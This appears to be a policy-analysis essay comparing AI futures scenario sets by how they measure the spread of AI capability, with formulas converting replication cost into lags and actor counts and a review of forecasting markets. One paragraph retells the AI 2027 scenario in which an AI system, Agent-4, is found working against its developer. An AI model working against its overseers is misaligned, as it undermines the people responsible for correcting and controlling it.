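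| July to September 2027 | Agent-3, then Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini for the public, limited API access to Agent-3 for the Five Eyes | DeepCent is two months behind, and China has 10% of the compute |

The gap between the first two columns of systems is the most unusual part of this encoding. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, partly because it prefers to use the model for its own research. Only about 250 people know the model's full capabilities, 200 at the company and 50 in government, and several of them are spies. OpenBrain had promised to share models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so British officials are not told about the model. Measuring the frontier by released products would show no change in January 2027, when the gap was starting to matter.

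Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 came nine months before OpenBrain first holds back a model in *AI 2027*. Unlike OpenBrain, Anthropic gave dozens of outside organisations access. In *AI 2027*, allied governments get limited access to Agent-3 only in August, a month after the public gets the weaker Agent-3-mini. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, allies get access before the public. Both orders are plausible, and they are compatible once a scenario specifies which version of the model each group receives.

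China's lag falls from six months to two, which looks like a catch-up. It is much less reassuring for China when measured in research. In early 2026, AI tools make OpenBrain's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without them, so six months' lag is worth about nine months of ordinary research. The speed-up rises from 10 times in June 2027 to 25 times in August. At an average of 17.5, a two-month lag is worth 35 months. (This covers only better algorithms. Compute keeps growing at its normal rate, so overall progress speeds up by less.)

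Compute shares also need care, because a country's share can fall while its compute grows. The AI Futures Project gives China the equivalent of 3 million H100 chips in mid-2026. A year later, DeepCent's main site alone has 5 million, which is 60% of the national total, so China must have about 8.3 million. Its compute has nearly tripled, but its share of the world's has fallen from 12% to 10%. A writer should use the share to judge whether China can overtake the United States, and the quantity to judge whether it can train a particular dangerous model.

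Shares can also be measured by company or by country. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute in August 2027, and American companies together have 70%. The White House considers using the Defense Production Act to transfer the trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%. The American share would stay at 70%, but the other American developers would lose almost all their ability to compete.

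AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the story, addresses another ambiguity by distinguishing who owns compute from who uses it. It projects that the two or three largest AI developers will each use 15% to 20% of the world's compute. Counting by ownership would give OpenAI a far smaller share, since it rents most of its compute.

Outsiders can compare the story's numbers with events. Its six-month Chinese lag in 2026 was close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. Its estimate of China's share of compute looks less accurate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of leading AI chips' computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The definitions differ, and *AI 2027* includes smuggled chips, which provide 30% of China's growth in the year to mid-2026. But removing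 them would lower its figure only from 12% to about 10%, so the story probably overstated China's share. The expected concentration among American developers has better support. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole, although it warns that there is too little data for a stable trend.

The largest omission in AI 2027 is open-weight models. After one matches Agent-0 in early 2026, they disappear from the story, at least until it splits into two endings in October 2027. The government in the scenario thinks terrorists with Agent-3-mini's weights might destroy civilisation, but we aren't told what terrorists could already download. Epoch AI's four-month lag would put an open-weight equivalent of Agent-3 in July 2027, unless export controls or secrecy had made the lag much longer. AI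 2027 may well assume a longer lag, but it would need to state this for a planner to use the scenario to prepare for misuse.

### Regional shares in *Europe 2031*

*Europe 2031*, a later scenario project, builds on the AI Futures Project's compute estimates. Its *Compute Forecast* projects regional shares of AI compute to 2031. By default, countries outside the United States, China and Europe would together have around 11% by the end of the decade, more than Europe's share.

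In the forecast, owning a meaningful share of the world's AI compute gives a continent bargaining power, so foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off its access to models. Compute therefore helps protect that access, as well as being used to build or run AI.

The argument depends on who controls the machines as well as where they are. One project behind the 11% is a five-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates that OpenAI announced. Hosting such a site would give the Emirati government much less influence than owning it. A regional share of compute also doesn't account for any protection from open weights.

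### The OECD's capability scenarios

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) has no diffusion axis. It describes four futures, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For each, it scores the most capable AI systems from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. Problem solving, for example, reaches 2 if progress stalls and 5 if it accelerates.

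Each scenario has two variants, and all eight change what AI can do. For example, Forgetful AI has a poor memory, and Digital-Only AI remains bad at physical tasks. None changes who can build, run or use the systems, so a government couldn't tell from the set whether the human-level systems of 2030 belong to one company or are free to download.

The paper treats ownership and distribution as influences on the pace of progress. Hobbs and colleagues think the concentration of money, computing power and talent in a few companies could speed progress up or slow it down, depending on whether consolidation or diversity is better for research. They don't choose between the two. When they say that "diffusion" continues in the scenario where progress stalls, they mean adoption of existing systems.

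Leaving access out is defensible because the paper is meant to provide a baseline for thinking about capabilities, and a user who cares about access can add it as a separate variable. Three levels of access would produce twelve combinations, few enough for a workshop to check.

However, some of the twelve would be less believable than others. If progress stalls soon after 2025, trailing developers have more than four years to reach a frontier that is hardly moving. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by months, so they would almost certainly catch up unless their developers stopped publishing them. A scenario in which progress stalls and only two companies have advanced AI therefore needs an explanation, such as a ban on open weights. The same concentration needs no special explanation if progress accelerates, because the frontier could keep moving away from trailing developers.

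The lower end of the set is also out of date. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI systems complete four-hour software tasks about half the time in mid-2030. The Government Office for Science reports that the frontier had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month in which the OECD published the paper. A stall that began now would leave others much more capable models to copy than those in the scenario.

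The OECD's levels could still help define capability tiers, because they are absolute and describe abilities in ordinary language. One could ask, for example, when a system that reaches level 4 in problem solving will be available for anyone to download. The answer would be useful only if somebody regularly tested open-weight systems against the indicators.

### What the sets share and omit

The table compares the five sets, with the Government Office for Science's 2026 edition included for reference.

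| Set | Role of diffusion | Measure | Values | Do ownership and access vary separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Axis | Combined score | 1 to 5 | No, one score covers both |
| Centre for Future Generations | Axis, with yes-or-no parameters behind it | Length of lead, and public weights | One year, and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Partly, as no core parameter covers access through a service |
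| AI Futures Project | Outcome of the story | Lag, compute share, and who can use each model | 2 to 9 months, and 20% of compute for the leader | Yes, they change at different times |
| Europe 2031 | Forecast quantity | Regional share of compute | About 11% outside the US, China and Europe | Access partly depends on ownership |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Influence on progress | None | None | Neither varies between scenarios |

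The sets that give diffusion a value all pay close attention to who builds AI or owns the machines, and they generally treat China as the main challenger to an American lead. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups behind the sets have had many chances to learn from each other and to make the same mistakes. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios, as did Hobbs and Docherty. The Centre also used *AI 2027*'s compute projections as upper bounds for its own, and *Europe 2031* starts from the same forecast.

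Replication cost has almost no role in any of the sets. *AI 2027* says that Agent-3-mini is ten times cheaper than Agent-3, but this is the cost of using the model and reveals little about the cost of building one. The Centre projects the size of each year's largest training run, including runs for models that stay inside a company, but it doesn't project what a smaller developer could achieve.

The Centre's parameters also leave out the reversibility of access to closed services, meaning how easily a provider or government could end it. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that this can matter within days. Decentralised Mayhem does make clear that nobody can take back published weights.

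A shared vocabulary wouldn't make the values comparable either. By the Centre's definition, *AI 2027* has no clear front-runner before its endings, because OpenBrain's best competitors are never a year behind. Yet OpenBrain has twice China's compute and is doing research at 25 times the normal speed. A one-year threshold may be sensible when progress is gradual, but it is far too long when two months produce nearly three years of research. The Centre uses the same threshold in Plateau and Takeoff, so the parameter doesn't mean the same thing in both.

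### Combinations that rarely appear

Scenarios often have a few developers building AI that many people use. This pattern appears in Big AI, in Transformation Economy, and in *AI 2027* after the release of Agent-3-mini. It makes business sense because a dominant company earns more by selling its services to everyone than by keeping them scarce.

Scenarios much more rarely have a dominant builder that lets everyone *run* its best system. A Bright Winter comes fairly close, since some companies publish their older or smaller models, but the leader keeps its best one. None of the scenarios discussed here has a single front-runner that publishes everything. Such a world would be unusual but not absurd, since a chip company or a government might give away models to increase demand for its hardware or to weaken foreign competitors. Diffusion would then look excellent, but it could decline if the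 publisher stopped releasing its new models.

Scenarios with many builders but narrow access are just as rare, although the Centre gave a reason to expect them. It notes, when explaining why it left mass uptake out of its core parameters, that developers in an arms race would probably delay commercial products. Ten countries could each have a frontier system and keep it for their own researchers and armed forces. Diffusion would then look wide if measured by the number of builders, even though the public had no access.

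Several companies already reserve their strongest cyber capabilities for vetted users, so part of the combination of many builders and scarce access exists today. But open-weight models are only months behind, so access doesn't stay narrow for long. A scenario with many builders and lasting scarcity would therefore also need strict control over weights.

Omitting these combinations might be harmless if they were very unlikely, but it is more worrying when considering them would change a policy. For example, in a world where rival governments kept their systems secret, breaking up a large AI company might only create more secret programmes. A competition authority that saw only scenarios where more builders meant wider access might miss this and assume that the breakup would help the public.

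### How much detail the purpose requires

Some of the differences between the sets reflect their purposes. A story can place DeepCent two months behind because it describes only one future. Workshop participants who cross several uncertainties would struggle to track a different lag for each month in every scenario, so they need a few coarse levels.

Coarse levels can still be clearly defined. The Centre's parameters have only two values, compared with the Government Office for Science's five, but they are easier to apply because "at least 1 year ahead" is a clear test. The threshold may be in the wrong place, but users can see it and move it. A scenario set's purpose explains how many levels it has much better than it explains why they lack definitions.

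Precise numbers can also make a forecast look more certain than it is. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. They have since said that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were later. "Two months" therefore illustrates a very close race, and it isn't precise enough to support plans that depend on the difference between two months and three.

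Near the end of the main story, researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and some want to stop using it. The argument for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind, so an American pause could give China the lead. A workshop could test that argument by putting DeepCent fourteen months behind and keeping everything else the same. Participants who would still refuse to pause must have a reason other than the race with China.

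## Converting between measures and writing one into a scenario set

Published scenario sets express diffusion in months, compute shares or scores, so readers have to convert between measures to compare them. Some conversions take one line of algebra, but they work only while every actor has to build its own system from inputs it can buy.

### From cost to dates, counts and lags

Rearranging the decline formula for replication cost gives the time *t*, in years, before an actor with budget B can build a capability that first cost C<sub>0</sub> and gets cheaper by a factor *r* each year:

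*t* = ln(C<sub>0</sub>/B) / ln(*r*)

As before, a $100 million capability becomes affordable to an actor with $1 million after 4.2 years if *r* is 3 and after 1.7 years if *r* is 16. If the actor's budget also grows by a factor *g* each year, ln(*r*) becomes ln(*r*) + ln(*g*). A budget that doubles every year shortens the 4.2-year wait to 2.6 years.

We can convert this into a count of actors if we have a list of their budgets, because every actor with at least C<sub>0</sub>/*r*<sup>*t*</sup> to spend can afford the capability at time *t*. Suppose 4 actors can spend $100 million, 12 can spend $30 million, 40 can spend $10 million and 300 can spend $1 million.

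| Years later | Actors that can afford it, *r* = 3 | Actors that can afford it, *r* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 56 |
| 2 | 16 | 356 |
| 3 | 56 | 356 |
| 5 | 356 | 356 |

If *r* is 3, the count doesn't change in the first year, because the cost falls only to $33 million and the next group has $30 million. A smooth fall in cost can therefore make the count jump.

Epoch AI uses a similar method to project model counts from investment, reaching over 200 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2030. That count uses a fixed compute threshold, but the compute needed for a fixed capability falls over time, so the number of models with that capability should grow faster.

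The formula also gives the lag between a leader that spends B<sub>L</sub> and a follower that spends B. The follower reaches each level ln(B<sub>L</sub>/B) / ln(*r*) years later. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is 25 months behind if *r* is 3 and 10 months behind if *r* is 16.

Converting a lag back into a spending ratio helps check the other estimates. A four-month lag would mean that the leader spends only 1.4 times as much as the best open-weight developer if *r* is 3, or 2.5 times as much if *r* is 16. If the true ratio is nearer ten, the same lag would require an *r* of about 1,000, far above any central estimate. Open-weight developers are therefore probably doing more than waiting for costs to fall. Distillation may explain part of the difference, and leaders may also spend much of their money on things that don't raise their scores.

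### What breaks the conversions

The formulas assume that each actor builds the capability for itself. If one of the four leaders in the example publishes its weights on the first day, any of the 356 actors that owns machines able to run the model can have a copy, but only four can build one. The formula still gives the dates when the others could build their own, which matters if the publisher later stops releasing models.

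It also assumes that an actor can buy as much computing as its budget allows. Under an export cap, B should be the smaller of the actor's budget and the value of the computing it can legally get. A company with $100 million but only 1,700 chips gets about 4.1 million chip-hours from a 100-day run, worth $8.2 million at $2 an hour. The company has to wait 2.3 years if *r* is 3, or 11 months if *r* is 16, for a capability that it could build at once without the cap.

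The third assumption is that *r* stays constant. Restricted access can lower *r* by taking away the stronger models that followers learn from. If *r* is 16 for a year, then drops to 3 when the leaders close their services to outsiders, the actor with $1 million waits 2.7 years instead of 1.7.

Even without such shocks, the result is a count of actors that *could* build the capability. Many won't want to, particularly if they can rent or download it, so the number that do will usually be lower.

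### Three worlds that the measures rank differently

The three invented worlds below are set in 2030. The frontier includes systems that only vetted users can reach.

- **Single Seller:** One company builds every frontier system and sells access to anyone for $5 a month.
- **Closed Club:** Fifteen developers in nine countries compete at the frontier. They reserve their best systems for their own governments and a few hundred vetted organisations.
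- **Heavy Weights:** Three developers publish the weights of everything they build. The best model needs a $2 million machine, and its answers take so much computing that hosting companies charge $1,000 a month.

| Measure | Single Seller | Closed Club | Heavy Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best downloadable model | 24 months | 18 months | None |
| Developers within a year of the frontier | 1 | 15 | 3 |
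| Cost of building last year's best system | $2 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| Access regime for the best system | Public service | Vetted access | Public download |
| People who can afford and may use the best system | 3 billion | 200,000 | 30 million |

Capability is most widely held in Heavy Weights if measured by lag or cost, in Closed Club if measured by the number of developers, and in Single Seller if measured by the number of people who can use it. No scenario clearly ranks first by access regime, because a download allows deeper access than a $5 service but reaches far fewer people.

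Lag and cost agree here because newcomers can learn from the published weights. If the three developers stopped publishing, the two measures would diverge, because the lag would grow with every month of progress while the cost of building last year's best system might stay low for some time.

The conversion formula also exposes a weakness in Single Seller. Dozens of companies could raise $2 billion, so the formula predicts more than one builder. To make the monopoly believable, the writer has to add another barrier, such as the seller's control of the chip supply.

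### Does faster progress mean narrower access?

The Government Office for Science wants its axes to be independent, but Annex B of its 2026 scenario set links higher capability to lower distribution for two main reasons. Slower progress may let open-weight developers catch up, and high capability would probably come from leading companies with vast data and compute, which would give them more control over access.

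The office qualifies the first reason by noting that the gap has shortened despite rapid progress. The lag formula helps explain how this can happen. If leaders and followers use the same methods and the ratio of their budgets is constant, faster improvement in those methods *shortens* the lag in months, although the gap in capability stays the same. Faster progress lengthens the lag when it comes from something followers can't match, such as a secret method or a much larger cluster.

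Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. Yet its estimates of the open-weight lag have stayed at three to four months since late 2025. A sudden jump can still leave followers behind on some tasks. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models had not caught up with the first reasoning models after 11 months on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

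A given lag in months is a larger gap in capability when progress is fast, so whether the axes are independent depends partly on the choice of measure.

The second reason explains why there would be few builders better than it explains why there would be few users. In the office's own Transformation Economy, two companies build the leading systems, but AI is affordable for most purposes. High costs also don't stop a company from publishing what it has built. According to the annex, constraints severe enough to stall progress could even have the opposite effect, by letting open-weight developers reach the frontier.

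The Take-Off narrative includes a stronger reason that the annex's entry on capability omits. In the narrative, developers stop publishing weights partly to prevent malicious use. Events in 2026 support this, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview over what it could do, and the US government briefly suspended that model's successors. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after holding it back for only two weeks, so danger doesn't make every developer cautious.

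### The missing combination

The office's first set included Unpredictable Advanced AI, a future with the highest scores for both capability and access. In it, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents, helped by prominent researchers who leave the large labs because they worry about concentrated power. The workshop experts had judged that high capability fits best with controlled access, but the office kept this scenario as an exception.

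The second set has no such future. Three of its scenarios have a capability score of 3 or more, and their distribution scores are 3, 1 and 2. The set also no longer has a scenario in the opposite corner, where AI Disappoints scored 1 on both axes.

The correlation between the two scores is about +0.2 in the first set and −0.6 in the second. Each set has only five scenarios, so these correlations describe the sets and are not evidence about how AI develops. Removing Unpredictable Advanced AI changes the first correlation to −0.1, and using the annex's conflicting score for Slow Burn changes the second to −0.5.

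The omission matters because very capable AI could become widely held by 2030. A leading developer might publish its best model to weaken a competitor, a cheaper training method might spread quickly, or someone might steal and leak the weights. None of these looks likely in a given year, but the office disregards likelihood when it chooses scenarios.

A planner who uses only the second set can test policies against very capable AI that somebody controls, or against widely held AI that is less capable. Suppose the Home Office relies on AI companies to report suspicious users. This works poorly in Open Frontier, where criminals can run their own models, but an official may conclude that the most capable systems will remain under supervision. The first set challenged that assumption by raising the question of whether rules for the original developers would be enough if other people could adapt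 a highly capable system after its release.

Planners would also miss some benefits, such as the breakthroughs in healthcare and green technology that academics make with the open systems in Unpredictable Advanced AI. A set that pairs wide access only with slow progress can make it look as if planners must choose between the independence that openness brings and scientific advance.

The omission can be defended because five scenarios can't cover everything, and the second set gained a more hopeful future in exchange. Users can easily restore the missing combination. One of the shocks the office suggests is that big technology companies fail to catch up after somebody else gains an edge. A workshop could apply this shock to Augmented Growth by having an open-weight developer take the lead in 2029, then check which policies still work.

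### Statements that somebody can check

To make a level of diffusion observable, the writer has to give a measure, an actor group, a date and a source. The choice of measure matters because Epoch AI reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by longer in cyber than in general capability. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* finds that two indexes of general capability also give diverging lags for the same models.

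The statements below are examples for a high-diffusion future. All scores should come from a single edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Measure | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | On 31 December 2029, at least one downloadable model scores as high on the ECI as the best model on general release on 30 June 2029. | Epoch AI's scores and the developers' release dates |
| Count | On 31 December 2029, at least ten developers, counted by parent company, have trained and released a model within 10 ECI points of the best released model. | Epoch AI's scores and company filings |
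| Cost | By 31 December 2029, a developer has trained a model that scores at least 159 on the ECI, with a final run costing under $5 million at market rents. | The developer's report, or Epoch AI's estimate if there is none |
| Access regime | Throughout the last three months of 2029, any adult in the UK can use the best released model for £30 a month or less, without vetting. | Providers' published prices and terms, saved monthly |

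A score of 159 is roughly the level of GPT-5.5 Pro, so the cost statement refers to a fixed level of capability. The statements on lag, count and access are relative to the frontier. A low-diffusion future would need its own thresholds, such as a lag of more than 18 months, because a statement could be false when its threshold is narrowly missed or when there is a monopoly.

The source also needs a backup. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* covers training runs of at least 10<sup>27</sup> operations before June 2027. Developers' statements take precedence over Epoch AI's estimates, and if neither exists, the organisers will consult experts or other research groups.

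Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) shows the need for a substitute. Forecasters gave a 90% chance that the government would identify a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to report such models. The models still existed, but the question depended on an official judgement.

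Press reports can be an even weaker source. One question on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, is whether the media will report, with a valid calculation, a training run in China above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before 2027. The answer would be "no" even if such a run took place but stayed secret.

### What forecasters expect

The closest match to a lag statement is a set of Manifold questions based on a list by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. In these questions, the delay is the time between the release of the best open model and the release of the earliest closed model that matched it, judged by average scores on diverse benchmarks. This is a backward lag measured on the open model's release day.

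In May 2026, traders expected a delay of 9.3 months for 2027, with a 50% chance of more than six months and a 26% chance of more than twelve. The 26% figure now looks high. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the September 2026 frontier by December. Any better open model released in 2027 must match a later frontier, so the delay can't be much more than 15 months even at the end of that year.

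The Manifold market for 2030 is too unstable to use as evidence. Traders put the chance of a delay above 24 months at 19% in September 2025 and 62% in April 2026. A few bets can move a market this thin, and the lags measured over those seven months don't justify such a change.

FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) has a much stricter condition. An open-weight model must lead a major aggregate leaderboard on at least 25% of days in 2027, or 91 days, with tied days counting as half. FutureSearch's automated forecast is 13%, but it gives a 35% to 45% chance that an open model takes first place at least briefly. The two figures differ because a typical leader keeps its place for only about seven weeks. On these numbers, a scenario in which open models reach the frontier is about three times as likely as one in which they stay there.

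In contrast, *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that American closed labs will "clearly draw ahead", despite fairly clear evidence that recent open models are capable.

Other questions show how much the wording matters:

- On Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, which had a deadline of 2027, the answer was yes. The capability was fixed, so followers only had to reach it once.
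- RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, used a moving target. The answer was no for 2024 and yes for 2025, and the 2026 question was annulled.
- In Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond*, the threshold was 7 percentage points on a science test. The gap started at 8.3 points, and traders later reported gaps of 4.2 and 11.1. One warned that the test was becoming too easy, which would squeeze the gap whatever happened to real ability.

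Forecasts of the number of frontier developers are harder to find. The closest Metaculus question is how many new labs will be leading labs within two years of their founding before 2030. In a November 2025 snapshot, 33 forecasters gave 44.9% to "2 or 3", 40.8% to "0 or 1" and 11.2% to "4 or 5". The question doesn't cover how many existing developers will drop out, so the forecast can't give a total.

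Existing forecasting questions cover replication cost least well. Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced* is about whether a single run costing over $1 billion will be announced by the end of 2026. It stood at 55% with no traders, and it covers what a leader spends rather than what a newcomer would need to spend. A forecasting site could fill this gap with a question like the cost statement above.

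### Choosing two or three measures

Each measure suits a different decision. The lag of downloadable models is useful for preparing against misuse, the number of independent developers for assessing dependence on suppliers, and the price and terms of public services for decisions involving schools or small firms. Replication cost is the best guide to whether new developers could appear.

A general-purpose set could reasonably use the lag of the best downloadable model, the number of developers near the frontier, and the terms on which the public can use the best system. Together, these three measures distinguish Single Seller, Closed Club and Heavy Weights. Without the measure of public access, Single Seller would look the narrowest of the three, although it has by far the most users.

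These three would leave out replication cost. Two countries could rely on free downloads and have the same lag, but if publication stopped, one might be able to build a replacement for $100 million while the other had no legal way to buy the chips. They also would not show how quickly a provider or government could end access, or how far unreleased systems were ahead of public ones. A writer can cover these in the narrative without adding another axis, as long as each scenario gives a date, a price or a named decision-maker.
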